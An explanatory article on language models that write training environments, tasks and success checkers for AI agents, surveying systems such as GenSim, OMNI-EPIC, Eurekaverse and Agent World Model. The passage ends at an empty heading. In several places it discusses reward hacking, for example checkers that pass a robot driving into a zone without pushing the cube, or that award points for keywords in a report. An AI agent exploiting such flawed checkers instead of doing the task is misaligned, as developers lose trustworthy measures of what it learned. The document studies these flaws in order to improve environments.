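# Language models that write training environments and tasks for AI agents

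## What a training environment contains and which parts a language model writes

A training environment is a program in which an AI agent, a system that chooses one action after another in pursuit of a goal, can practise. The program keeps track of a situation, such as a robot and its surroundings or the files on a computer. When the agent acts, the program updates the situation and returns what the agent can now perceive. Until recently, people wrote nearly all such programs by hand. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used large language models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, which generate text and code, to write them. These models now write games, obstacle courses for robots and whole software applications, along with the agents' goals and the code that checks whether the agents reach them.

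### Two ways of learning

*OpenAI Gym* (2016) defines reinforcement learning as the branch of machine learning that deals with making sequences of decisions. The agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions, which at first may be close to random. It acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The algorithm relies only on the reward, so somebody has to define what counts as doing the task, even if nobody knows how to do it. In one common algorithm for language models, described in the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the agent makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If the task is so hard that every attempt fails, or so easy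 that every attempt succeeds, all the differences are zero and the agent learns nothing from it.

Learning from demonstrations starts from recordings of a task done well. Training pushes the policy towards the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. The demonstrator may be a person, a planning program or a stronger model. Li and colleagues note that, for language-model agents, the recordings usually come from a teacher model. This method also needs environments, because the teacher needs somewhere to act and somebody must sort the successful recordings from the failures. It tends to be steadier than trial and error, but it limits the learner to what the demonstrator could do.

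### The parts of an environment

Researchers usually describe an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. In the notation of Li and colleagues this is the tuple

⟨S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ⟩

S is the set of states the environment can be in, and A the set of actions open to the agent. P is the transition rule: given a state and an action, it fixes the probability of each possible next state. R, the reward function, turns a state and an action into a number. The agent does not see the state itself. It receives an observation from the set Ω, according to the observation rule O. The last symbol, γ, is a discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1, which makes a reward k steps in the future count only γᵏ as much as one now. The agent's aim is a policy π with the highest expected return,

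J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards it collects. When the agent is a language model, the model is the policy, and an action is a stretch of text or a call to some tool.

A working program needs three things that the tuple omits: a starting state, a condition that ends the attempt, and a success checker, which is the code or model that decides whether the agent completed the task. In practice, each part becomes a function with an agreed name. OpenAI's Gym toolkit made this kind of common interface standard, so that one learning algorithm could run in many environments. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes Gym's maintained successor. Board and card games can be split into similar functions. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) has a model write functions that apply a move, list the legal moves, identify the player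 whose turn it is, return the payoffs at the end, and show each player what that player is allowed to see. An environment is therefore largely a small set of functions that implement a description in words, and language models could already write functions from descriptions.

### A bridge with moving segments

In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a language model proposes tasks for a simulated robot and then programs them. The robot can stand still, drive forward or backward, turn either way, or jump. One task is to cross a bridge with moving segments. Its description calls for two platforms 20 metres apart, joined by five coloured segments, each 3 metres long, that rise and fall every two seconds, slightly out of step. The robot has to time its jumps to reach the far platform.

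Claude 3 Opus wrote a Python class from that text. Its reset function sets the clock to zero and puts the robot on the first platform. The step function, which is the tuple's transition rule, records the robot's distance from the far platform, passes the chosen action to PyBullet, an existing physics simulator, and moves the segments along their sine waves. The reward function gives the robot a reward for every moment it stays on the bridge or a platform, and another for getting closer to the far side. The termination function ends the attempt when the robot falls. A fifth function, the success checker, checks whether the robot reached the far platform.

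The description and the code differ slightly. The description has five 3-metre segments, which total 15 metres, but the code places the platforms' facing edges 17 metres apart. The code sensibly makes each segment 3.4 metres long to fill the gap. A later task in the same run, which adds one-metre gaps between the segments, contains a more harmful error. Its description says the robot succeeds when it "reaches the end platform", but the checker requires the robot to be within 0.25 metres of the centre of a platform 3 metres square. The code apparently uses half the platform's thickness where half its length would have made sense. A robot standing a metre from the centre has reached the platform by any ordinary reading, so the checker would produce a false fail by rejecting it. The agent passed anyway, probably because the reward function kept drawing it towards the centre.

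The reward function and the success checker both grade the agent, but the reward function guides its learning, while the checker tests whether it completed the task. For the task "run forward", Faldor and colleagues explain, the checker need only test whether the robot has passed some point on the track. Using that test as the only reward would give a beginner no guidance, so the reward function gives credit for forward speed and for leg movements that resemble running. These extra terms can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward without doing what the task intends. They argue that the checker is less exposed because it plays no part in the learning. That protection disappears when the checker also supplies the reward, as it often does for language-model agents (one point for a pass, nothing for a fail). If the checker then passes an agent that did not do the task, the agent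 is trained to repeat whatever earned the pass.

### Four degrees of generation

In the most limited case, the generator only chooses numbers. People write the simulator and set ranges for obstacle positions or physical quantities such as friction, and the generator picks values within those ranges.

A language model can write the levels in which an agent trains. In *Environment Curriculum Generation via Large Language Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot on obstacle courses that GPT-4o wrote as Python functions. Each function takes a difficulty value, which can, for instance, shorten the platforms, and returns a grid of terrain heights and eight points for the robot to reach. GPT-4o does not change the robot, the physics or the reward function, which people designed.

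*OMNI-EPIC* goes further, with a model that writes the objects, their motion, the reward, the ending condition and the checker. Only PyBullet and the robot are ready-made. For an agent that works at a computer, a whole environment is more like a folder of files. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), a model writes the instruction, the starting files, a reference solution, the tests that serve as the checker, and the set-up of a Docker container, an isolated software system in which everything runs.

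The most radical option replaces simulator code with a world model, a neural network trained on past observations and actions to predict the next observation. Those predictions serve as the agent's environment. Genie 3, discussed in the survey *Scaling Environments for LLM Agents in the Era of Learning from Interaction* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), generates an interactive three-dimensional world in real time this way. Developers don't have to write rules for splashing water, but a checker can no longer simply look up the robot's coordinates. Several papers also use "world model" for simulators written as code, which can mislead because code, unlike a network's predictions, can be read and tested line by line.

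### Choosing environments to suit the learner

The idea of letting a program choose an agent's training environments predates language models that could write them. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named this idea unsupervised environment design and defined it formally. The developer supplies an environment with some features left open, represented by a set Θ of free parameters added to the tuple. A generator takes the current policy as input and returns a probability distribution over settings of Θ for that policy to train in next. As the policy improves, the environments change, forming a curriculum.

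Dennis and colleagues use the example of a maze whose parameters are the positions of the obstacles and the goal. If the generator places blocks at random, they seldom line up into walls, so the agent rarely trains on anything like a maze. A generator rewarded when the agent fails soon walls off the goal, and the agent learns nothing from an unsolvable maze. Dennis and colleagues therefore added a second agent and scored the generator by regret, here the second agent's return minus the learner's. Both agents get zero return in an impossible maze, so the regret is zero. The generator scores well only on mazes that the second agent can solve and the learner can't yet.

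However well environments are scored, a generator can produce only those its parameters describe. A generator that only arranges walls in a maze, for example, cannot produce a moving bridge. Liang and colleagues object that earlier methods needed hand-built generators and covered only small spaces of variation, such as layouts of a flat maze. Faldor and colleagues make the same objection to predefined sets of obstacles. A language model widens the parameter space Θ from lists of numbers to programs. In principle, Python can express any environment that a computer can simulate, although *OMNI-EPIC* used only one simulator.

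A hand-built maze generator may produce a dull or impossible maze, but the maze always runs, and the same tested line of code always checks whether the agent reached the goal. When a language model writes a new program for an environment, the program may fail to run or may misjudge whether the agent succeeded.

*BYTESIZED32* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 by showing it one complete text game, several hundred lines of Python about an everyday task, and asking for a new game to a given specification. Of the 96 games collected, 28% ran without errors in a test that tried sequences of up to three actions. Returning the error messages to the model, up to three times, raised the share to 57%. Every repaired game contained the objects its specification required, and 94% contained the required actions, but a human player could win only 38% of the repaired games. One game required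 the player to shovel the soil back into a hole before burying the treasure in it. Another let the player carry water without a container.

Later systems write code that runs far more often. In *Agent2World* (2025), several cooperating agents built on GPT-4.1-mini research, write and test each program, and 90% of their games on the same benchmark ran. An automatic evaluator judged only 15% winnable. That figure isn't comparable to the human player's 38%, because Wang and colleagues found that their own automatic player missed about half of the winnable games. Still, it is no evidence that a game is playable because its code runs. Newer models also write games that depart from the rules they are given. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) compared generated game programs with reference versions over the first three moves. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the reference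 exactly in 8 of 27 attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 1 of 27. Exact agreement is a strict standard, and a game with slightly wrong rules may still be good practice, even though it isn't the game that was requested.

### Why demand grew

For years, researchers in robotics and games could manage with a modest number of shared environments. That changed when developers began to train language models as agents that write software, operate websites and call tools. Fixed collections of examples are poorly suited to training these agents. Huang and colleagues point out that they are expensive to make, are limited to what people already know how to do, and do not respond to the agent's actions. Their difficulty also stays the same as the agent improves. Practising on real systems, such as processing refunds in a working shop, is slow and risky, may expose private data, and rarely allows the agent to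 repeat the same situation.

Each simulated task, however, needs its own starting state and checker, and training requires a great many tasks. Huang and colleagues observe that in mathematics and programming, good new problems are hard to devise but answers are easy to verify, while the reverse is true in creative writing and health care. This probably explains why so much of the work on generated environments concerns software, where a test or a database query can show whether the agent completed the task.

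### Soundness, variety and transfer

The usefulness of generated environments for training depends on three things, one of which is soundness. In a sound environment, the program runs, some sequence of allowed actions completes the task, and the checker accepts all successful attempts and no others. *AutoGym* (2026) observes that most generators write a task before establishing that the environment contains a valid solution. *Envs-FORGE* guards against this by keeping an environment only if its reference solution passes the tests. This rule catches impossible tasks but not tests that also accept failed attempts, and because the same model writes the solution and tests together, one misunderstanding can affect both. Better evidence comes from comparing checkers with human judgement, deliberate attempts to fool them, and developers' accounts of their own checks.

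Variety is harder to see, because a collection of ten thousand tasks may consist largely of one task repeated with small changes. Faldor and colleagues imagine, for example, an agent kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. Researchers can study variety by working out in theory what a generator's objective rewards, or by measuring the tasks in finished collections. Li and colleagues judge that researchers have studied variety much less than correctness.

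Transfer means that an agent trained on generated tasks does better on tasks from elsewhere. Researchers test for it directly through controlled experiments with held-out tests, which they keep out of training, and through trials on physical robots. Unsound tasks can harm the result no matter how varied they are. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that an agent could carry out only 48.6% of the tasks in unchecked, model-written web environments, so many failures during training were caused by the environment and not the agent. Agents trained in verified environments learned more, but the held-out environments in that comparison were also synthetic, so it doesn't show how well those agents would do on websites that people built.

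## Systems that write robot and game simulations

Between October 2023 and the end of 2024, several research groups connected language models to existing simulators and built pipelines that proposed tasks, programmed them and trained agents on the results. They used GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Newer models have since surpassed these, so the reported error rates are out of date, though the order of the steps is less so.

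### GenSim: a library grown from ten tasks

Benchmarks for simulated robots used to contain tens or at most hundreds of tasks, because a person had to think up each one, program it and check that a robot could do it. *GenSim* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 for much of this work. It started with ten human-written tasks from Ravens, a benchmark in which a robot arm moves small objects around a table. A Ravens task is a short program that places the objects and then lists goals. Each goal specifies the objects to move, their target positions, a share of the total reward and an instruction in words. The simulator and the robot's basic motions already existed, so GPT-4 had far less to write than Claude did for the bridge with moving segments.

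GPT-4 first describes a task, then writes its code. The prompt for the description lists the available objects, some sample tasks, the names of past tasks (to discourage repeats) and examples of bad tasks with the reasons they are bad. GPT-4 returns a name, a one-sentence description and a list of objects. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters its output, to 1 for the description and 0 for the coding steps, so the task ideas vary while the code stays as predictable as possible.

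Before writing the code, the model picks a few programs from a library of stored tasks to use as references. For a task about building an arch from coloured blocks, it chose four files, including one for a block tower and one for another arch. The library starts with only the ten human-written tasks, but generated tasks are added and also become references. The researchers also kept an "error book" of typical mistakes, such as referring to object files that don't exist or making a block too large to stack, and included it in the prompts.

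If the code runs and a scripted robot can complete the task, GPT-4 judges in three separate calls whether the task is interesting enough, given what the library already holds, and whether the code matches the description. The task enters the library only if the answers agree. In one rejected task, the robot had to move L-shaped blocks into new fixtures in a fixed order of colours from left to right. In one call, GPT-4 judged the task too similar to a stored one. In another, it identified that the code placed the fixtures at random and followed a list of colours, so the order did not depend on left-to-right position.

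GenSim's exploratory mode produced 120 tasks. In its goal-directed mode, the user names a target task and the model proposes simpler tasks that lead up to it.

Wang, Ling and colleagues measured the generator with three nested pass rates. A program is "syntax-correct" if it has no syntax errors and the answer follows the required format. It is "runtime-verified" if it also runs without errors, and "task completed" if a demonstration then succeeds, with the scripted robot reaching every subgoal and collecting the full reward. A program that fails one test counts as failing all the later ones, so

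syntax-correct ≥ runtime-verified ≥ task completed.

Separating the description from the code and supplying reference programs produced higher pass rates than asking for everything in a single prompt.

The completion rate comes closest to a test of feasibility, since it shows that some sequence of actions earns the reward, but it does not test whether the reward matches the description. For example, the instruction for one program printed in the paper is to build a pyramid in each of four zones, with red, blue, green and yellow blocks from bottom to top. The code gives a robot the full reward for putting the red, blue and green blocks in the bottom row of each pyramid and a yellow block in the row above, which leaves two of the six places empty.

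Sun, Harini and colleagues (2024), in *FactorSim*, ran into the same problem when they reused GenSim's pass rates. A program for the task "build a wheel" could count as completed even though the blocks ended up in a shape nothing like a wheel. The scripted robot could also fail at valid tasks. In a task about filling a container with balls, it failed because the balls tended to roll out of its view. Both groups therefore added human inspection. Three people checked 30 GenSim tasks, mostly by watching videos, and their approval rates ranged from 41% to 80%, which suggests that they disagreed about what makes a good task.

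### OMNI-EPIC: a learning agent in the loop

GenSim can generate its whole library before any agent trains on it. In OMNI-EPIC, Faldor and colleagues made training part of the loop, so that an agent's successes and failures affect what the model proposes next. The system keeps an archive of tasks that agents have solved and tasks that they have tried and failed. It starts with three task descriptions and then repeats the following steps:

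1. The program picks an archived task at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, up to five solved and five failed.
2. Claude 3 Opus reads these examples and describes a new task that should be interesting and within the agent's reach.
3. Claude writes the environment. If the code fails to compile, Claude receives the error message and tries again, up to five times. After that the program drops the task.
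4. GPT-4o compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it adds nothing interesting.
5. An agent trains on the task, and the success checker tests the result.
6. A solved task joins the archive. If the agent fails, GPT-4o revises the environment, for instance by simplifying the world or changing the reward, and the agent tries again. The published settings allow one such revision before the task goes into the archive as a failure.

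The program finds similar tasks by converting each task's description and code into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing two embeddings u and v by the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|). Faldor and colleagues chose similar examples over contrasting ones so that the model would build on earlier tasks. They added the second check for interestingness because the model that proposes a task is shown only a small part of the archive and may repeat something in the rest. They also note that judging a solution is often easier for a model than producing a good one. In the run they describe most fully, however, GPT-4o discarded only one task, while agents solved 16 and failed at 6.

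Each task gets its own specialist agent, which usually starts with the policy from the most similar solved task and trains for two million steps, about an hour on two graphics processors. The archive visibly influenced the proposals. After an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later tasks involved crossing platforms without pushing anything. After another failed on a terrain full of obstacles, the next task had the same objective and fewer obstacles. When Faldor and colleagues left the failed tasks out of the prompt, the model again proposed tasks like them, and agents learned only 7 tasks. When they used randomly chosen examples instead of similar ones, agents learned 5. These figures seem to come from single runs, so they indicate at most that the retrieval step matters.

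A false pass has a lasting effect in this loop because the archive then lists an unlearned skill as a stepping stone. One environment printed in the paper asks the robot to push a cube into a target zone. Its checker measures the distance from the robot to the zone and ignores the cube, so a robot that just drove into the zone would pass. Its reward function makes the same mistake, rewarding the robot for approaching the zone without the cube. The program for a nearly identical task in the same run correctly measures the cube's distance. Separating the reward function from the checker, which Faldor and colleagues expected to limit reward hacking, offers little protection when one model writes both and makes the same mistake in each. In a user study with 50 participants, people's verdicts matched the checkers' 72.7% of the time.

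### The case for "Darwin Completeness"

Faldor and colleagues present OMNI-EPIC as a step towards what they call Darwin Completeness, the potential to generate any possible learning environment. They take the idea from a 2019 paper by co-author Jeff Clune about algorithms that would reach general intelligence by generating their own learning problems.

They look to evolution for principles because it is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, and they want an algorithm that can keep producing new kinds of challenge without end. An algorithm that can only vary obstacle courses cannot do that. Writing environments in code removes this limit in principle, because Python is Turing complete, meaning it can express any computation. Their examples of what such a system could create range from mathematics problems to the task of building a working computer inside the game Minecraft.

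Faldor and colleagues also note that this freedom creates a problem, because a search through all possible environments could go on forever producing tasks that are trivial, redundant or far too hard. Evolution's search took billions of years. They hope to shorten theirs with language models, which they argue have learned from human writing what people find interesting. They note that when researchers have tried to define interestingness with a formula, algorithms have found useless ways to satisfy it.

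Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that OMNI-EPIC is not yet Darwin Complete, mainly because it can build only what its one simulator, PyBullet, can simulate. They propose letting the system download other simulators, modify them or write its own, which they expect to require more capable models. The prompts also exclude mazes and any task that involves picking things up. Turing completeness doesn't guarantee variety either, because it describes only what a programming language can express, and a model that can use all of Python may still keep proposing bridges and platforms. Faldor and colleagues address this with measurements, including one of how widely the tasks spread across a map of embeddings. By that measure, the full system produced more varied tasks than versions without the archive or the judgements of interestingness.

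### Eurekaverse: courses that evolve with the robot

OMNI-EPIC trains a new specialist policy for every task. Eurekaverse, by Liang and colleagues, instead aims to train one policy that can handle any obstacle course, and it rewrites the courses as that policy improves. GPT-4o writes the courses from a prompt that includes the robot's dimensions, the size of the course (12 by 4 metres) and an instruction that each course should train one skill. The terrain grid stores only one height at each point, so the courses can't include tunnels or overhangs.

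Every course must pass an automatic check before a robot trains on it. The function must run, no point may be higher than 3 metres, and the height may change by at most 0.8 metres, twice the robot's standing height, from one goal to the next. A little over half of GPT-4o's courses passed. The failures included heights in the wrong units and calls to helper functions that GPT-4o had never written. To reduce the number of further queries, the program repairs some faults itself, such as by moving goals that lie outside the course and widening obstacles that are too narrow.

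In the first round, GPT-4o writes a separate set of ten courses for each of eight policies, which train separately and in parallel. The program then tests each policy on all the courses generated so far and picks the one that does best overall. The idea is that some sets will contain bad courses, and a policy that does well across all the sets has probably trained on a good one.

GPT-4o next revises the courses in the winner's set. Liang and colleagues write the update as

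θ̃ⱼ ∼ Λ_evol(θⱼ, θ_example)

where θⱼ is one of the winner's courses, θ_example is a fixed example in the prompt, and Λ_evol is GPT-4o with instructions for revising a course. The sign ∼ means that the new course θ̃ⱼ is a random draw from the model's possible answers. Repeating the draw eight times for each of the ten courses gives every policy in the next round a different set of descendants.

The revision prompt also includes the policy's results on the old course, such as how many goals it reached and how often its feet landed too near an edge. Under the prompt's instructions, GPT-4o should make the course harder if the policy reached over 80% of the goals, make it easier if the policy reached under 20%, and otherwise keep the difficulty and change the obstacles. These thresholds roughly apply the principle of learnability, which holds that an agent learns most from tasks it sometimes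 succeeds at.

A second, faster curriculum operates within each course. Simulated robots begin at the lowest of ten difficulty levels and move up or down depending on how many goals they reach. An earlier version of Eurekaverse also reused old courses on which the policy had recently improved the most. Liang and colleagues dropped this feature after finding that carefully tuning the difficulty levels made it unnecessary, which suggests that the success of such a system comes partly from settings that people adjust by hand.

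The same generated courses are used to train the policies and to choose the best one, so the selection can miss weaknesses that the courses don't test. Liang and colleagues compared the ranking with results on a separate benchmark designed by people, and found that the two rarely differed on which policy was best. As a precaution, each new policy starts from the winner with a probability of 75% and from the runner-up with a probability of 25%. A full run of five rounds took about 24 hours on eight graphics processors. The GPT-4o fees for writing the courses came to around $15, a small expense next to the training.

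### Furnished scenes, jointed objects and whole games

In *RoboGen* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 also chooses and arranges the objects for household tasks. Given a microwave with a door and a timer knob, it might propose heating a bowl of soup. The program searches a database of over 800,000 three-dimensional objects for the bowl and anything else the scene needs, and a second AI model, which can read images, rejects unsuitable results. GPT-4 chooses realistic sizes and positions, and makes sure that a window the robot has to close, for example, starts open. It then splits the task into sub-tasks and picks a method for each: reinforcement learning, motion planning, or an optimisation technique suited to soft materials such as dough. For reinforcement learning, it also writes the reward function. Wang, Xian and colleagues reasoned that language models' training data covers what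 objects are for but not forces and joint torques, so the simulator should supply the physics. The method runs each sub-task eight times and starts the next from the end state that earned the most reward, so a badly written reward function can spoil all the later sub-tasks.

*GenSim2* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended GenSim from blocks on a table to objects with moving parts, such as boxes with lids, and to tasks with several stages. Scripted picking and placing was no longer enough to produce demonstrations, so the researchers gave GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, a rendered image of the scene along with marked points on the objects. GPT-4V specified how the gripper should meet the object, and a motion planner worked out the path. Hua and colleagues reported that, for simple tasks, the whole pipeline ran without errors 94% of the time and solved the generated task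 78% of the time, against 94% and 58% for RoboGen. For tasks with several stages, the system did best when it combined simple tasks it had already generated. All of these ran without errors and 68% were solved, against 76% and 43% for RoboGen. These rates do not show whether an unsolved task was impossible or only too hard for the solver.

FactorSim generates whole two-dimensional games, rules included, from a description of about ten sentences. Sun and colleagues observed that models often went wrong by altering parts of a long program that had nothing to do with the current step. Their solution was to split the state s into separate variables, such as the positions of a red, a blue and a green puck, and to treat the next value of each as depending on only a few others. In the notation of the earlier tuple, the transition rule becomes a product of small pieces,

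P(s′ | s, a) = ∏ᵢ Pᵢ(s′[i] | s[Zᵢ], a),

where s′[i] is the next value of variable i and s[Zᵢ] contains just the variables that affect it. To make the red puck reappear after it hits the blue one, the model needs the positions of those two pucks and the code that already moves the red one. It never sees the code for the green puck. At each step it writes at most three functions, one to handle the player's input, one for the game's logic and one to draw the result.

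Sun and colleagues wrote automatic tests of the rules for eight games. GPT-4 with factored generation passed between 44% and 81% of them, depending on the game, compared with 21% to 46% when it wrote each game in one go. In Pong, however, GPT-4 did better by repeatedly debugging its own code, passing 75% of the tests compared with 61% for factored generation. Some of the weaker results seem to have come from models following the usual rules of familiar games, such as Pong or Flappy Bird, even when the description changed them. Another method, in which one model writes tests for another's code, did poorly because many of the tests were wrong or impossible to pass.

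### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*AnyTask* (2025) describes perhaps the closest successor to GenSim. Like GenSim, the system generates task descriptions and simulation code to collect demonstrations, but it explicitly aims for sim-to-real transfer, the use of simulated training on physical robots. It first builds a database of its available objects. It can then sample some objects and have a language model invent a task around them, or start from a task idea and look for objects that fit. Either way, the model has information about the available objects before it writes any code, which addresses GenSim's earlier problem with nonexistent objects. *AnyTask* represents tasks as code because code is less ambiguous than a verbal description and more flexible than a configuration file. It also adds detailed annotations to its demonstrations, whereas earlier robot datasets often had only one or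 a few sentences for each.

*ReGen* (2025) starts with a robot's or car's behavior, such as a path of movement, and has a language model work out what situation could have caused it. Developers can use this to produce rare cases on purpose. *SR-Platform* (2026) turns a plain-language request into a complete scene file for a simulator. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes SimWorld Studio, in which a generator uses an agent's results to adjust both the environments and the difficulty of the tasks.

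### What a working pipeline demonstrates

These systems showed that language models can write simulation code in quantity and that much of it runs. A gallery of generated tasks establishes little more than that unless an agent has attempted them. OMNI-EPIC's best-known figure maps the tasks generated in a 200-iteration run, which include rescue missions, football matches and building sites. To save time, Faldor and colleagues trained no agents for that run and assumed that every task could be solved.

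In one of those tasks, the robot must clear a building site by picking up 15 pieces of debris and placing each in the correct bin. The robot has no means of picking anything up, a limitation stated in the published prompt. The code counts a piece as picked up when the robot touches it and as placed when the piece touches the correct bin, which is a solid block with no opening. A robot could meet the success condition by nudging every piece against its bin and then driving back to its starting corner. The task might still be decent practice in pushing objects, though that isn't apparent from its description.

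Pipelines in which a scripted robot, a planner or a learning agent attempts the task offer better evidence, because a successful attempt shows that the checker can be satisfied. It doesn't show whether the checker matches the task description, or whether a thousand such tasks teach a thousand different things. *RoboPlayground* (2026) adds that systems of this kind mostly treat tasks as material for training, and typically lack ways to reproduce a task exactly or to trace which earlier task it came from. That makes it harder to find out which tasks helped training and which harmed it.

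GenSim, GenSim2, Eurekaverse and FactorSim all include experiments on whether practice on generated tasks carries over to other tasks, and some of these experiments use physical robots. Faldor and colleagues found that earlier practice helped their agents with later generated tasks, although they did not set out to test whether the agents generalise across tasks. Agents that inherited policies from earlier tasks solved a median of 63.2% of the tasks, against 36.8% for agents that started from scratch with the same amount of training per task.

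## Systems that write software environments for language-model agents

A language model that writes a simulated shop has to write the rules for events such as a customer cancelling an order, along with the customers, products and past orders the rules apply to. These rules differ between shops, and no equivalent of a physics engine supplies them. The systems built on PyBullet only had to add objects, goals and rewards, because the physics engine already computed what happens when a robot bumps into a box.

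The state of a software environment consists of rows in a database or files in a folder, so a program can easily copy it, restore it after an attempt, and compare it before and after to see what the agent changed. How much the language model has to write depends on how the agent acts. If the agent types commands into a terminal, as in *Envs-FORGE*, the operating system supplies most of the rules and the model mainly supplies files. If the agent calls an application's functions, the model writes the database and the functions. If the agent uses a browser, the model writes the web pages as well. In their survey, Li and colleagues say that the range of what models generate has gradually widened, from environments built around existing tasks, to ones based on real-world material, to ones written from scratch.

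Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, also use synthetic environments. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's pipeline for its V3.2 model created thousands of executable environments, but that the company released neither the pipeline nor the environments. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 200,000 training environments for MiniMax M2.5, but the figure doesn't specify how many were written by a language model.

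### One environment from start to finish

Wang and colleagues built an open alternative called Agent World Model, in which GPT-5 writes small applications that agents operate by calling functions, or tools. One example is a simplified version of the music service Spotify.

The pipeline begins with the names of 100 popular websites and has GPT-5 propose more sites and apps. A language-model classifier keeps only those whose users create, read, update and delete records. A program then discards any whose embedding similarity to an accepted one exceeds 0.85 and caps the number in crowded categories such as online shopping. This leaves 1,000 scenarios. The prompt's main criterion is whether invented data would be realistic enough to use. News sites fail because their articles are the product. Spotify passes in part, since a model can make up playlists and listening histories but not the music.

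GPT-5 next writes ten tasks for each scenario, before any of the software exists. These tasks serve as the requirements for the software. Each task must include all the details an agent needs, and it assumes that the user has already logged in. One Spotify task is to find the song "Blinding Lights" by The Weeknd and save it to an existing playlist called "Driving Vibes".

GPT-5 uses the ten tasks to determine which database tables the application needs. The Spotify environment has 25 tables, including ones for artists, albums, podcasts and listening history. GPT-5 then fills the tables with sample records that meet the starting conditions of every task. For the task above, the song has to be in the catalogue and the playlist has to exist. Environments average 18.5 tables and 129 records, so an agent searches through far less data than it would in a real service.

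GPT-5 first specifies each tool's inputs and outputs, then writes the code for all the tools in a single file. In early trials that skipped the specification, the tools were often inconsistent when an environment needed more than 30. The Spotify environment has 45 tools and about 2,400 lines of code. Agents reach the tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to software. In the earlier tuple, the database contents are the state, a tool call is an action, and the code that changes the database is the transition rule. Each attempt uses its own copy of the database, which allowed Wang and colleagues to run 1,024 attempts at once during training.

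Finally, GPT-5 writes a checking function for each task. The function for "Driving Vibes" looks up the song and compares the playlist in the database before and after the agent's attempt. It returns the number of tracks before and after, a list of the new ones, and a true-or-false value for whether the song is among them. GPT-5 then uses this output and a record of the agent's actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. The function looks for only one track with the right title and artist. If the catalogue contained the song twice, once as a single and once on an album, the function could return false for an agent that added the other copy, though GPT-5 could still detect the error from the list of new tracks.

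### What the filters catch

Like OMNI-EPIC, the pipeline returns errors to the model and allows up to five new attempts. Over 85% of the components ran on the first attempt. To save money, the pipeline accepts a database if fewer than 10% of its tables or sample records fail to load. The application only has to start, answer a status check and list its tools, and the pipeline doesn't test whether those tools can complete the tasks.

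Many finished environments therefore still contain bugs. Wang and colleagues had two models examine 100 of them. GPT-5.1 found at least one bug in 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 83%, although some affected only a few tools or unusual inputs. They judged that bugs blocked 14% and 11.5% of the tasks, respectively. When the researchers inspected the bugs themselves, they traced 44% to missing checks on unusual inputs and another 14% to operations that broke the database's rules, such as adding a duplicate where entries must be unique. Their prompt probably contributed to these bugs, because it forbids error handling and any checks on inputs beyond their type.

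The Spotify code, at least in the abridged form that Wang and colleagues print, also has a fault that error messages can't reveal. One tool is described as returning all playlists that the user owns or that others have shared with the user, but the code returns only those the user owns. Because the code runs without errors, the pipeline doesn't repair it. A comparison of generators also suggests that code can run and still be wrong. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the environments, 99% of the application code ran, against 86.8% for GPT-5, but slightly more of Claude's environments contained bugs (89% against 83%), though there were fewer bugs in each.

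As an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.1 completed 36.1%. About three in ten tasks were solved by neither model. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks are challenging, but bugs probably block some of the unsolved ones, and the pipeline has no reference solutions that could distinguish blocked tasks from hard ones. *AutoGym*, a paper by Amazon researchers, generated 300 tasks with Agent World Model for a comparison and kept 217 after reviewing the checkers and environments by hand. An environment costs less than a dollar to generate, so stricter filtering would be affordable, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it would improve quality.

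### Ready-made checks

ClawEnvKit makes tasks for agents like OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that works with a person's files and online services. Agent World Model writes new checking code for every task, but in ClawEnvKit the language model chooses from 15 kinds of check that people have already programmed, such as whether the agent called a certain tool or created a certain file.

Li and colleagues define an environment as E = (P, M, C), where P is the written task, M is the set of tools along with a log of every call, and C is a set of weighted checks. They point out that an agent in such an environment faces an endless variety of messages and conversations, while the underlying program stores only the contents of a few small databases. The generator can therefore specify P, M and C and leave the state changes to a library of 15 mock services, including email and calendar programs.

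A parser, itself a language-model call, splits the user's request into actions, objects and constraints. For example, it would extract "create event" as an action and "no deletion" as a constraint from a request to schedule an event without deleting any others. The generator then writes the task, the starting data and the settings for the checks. If no existing service fits, it designs a new one and asks the user to confirm it.

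The validator applies 12 structural rules, which require, for example, that the tools exist and that no check rewards an action the safety rules forbid. It also confirms that everything the parser extracted appears in the environment, and uses one language-model call to judge whether the task is possible. If an environment fails, the system tries again up to three times before dropping the task. The finished score is

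R = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness),

where safety is 0 if the agent does something forbidden and 1 otherwise, completion is the weighted sum of the checks, and robustness is the share of deliberately inserted service errors from which the agent recovers. Li and colleagues generated 1,040 environments this way for about $80.

Ready-made checks run reliably, but the model can still choose the wrong ones. In one published example, the agent has to restore a corrupted database from its journal, a log of recent changes. The environment's only file is a text file of instructions and details, so there is apparently no damaged database to restore. An agent gets 45% of the completion score for using words such as "journal", "recovery" and "integrity" in its report, and another 5% if a file with the right name exists. A language model grades the recovery for the remaining 50%. The environment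 follows the structural rules, and the language-model call meant to catch impossible tasks evidently failed to reject it.

### Working copies of real websites

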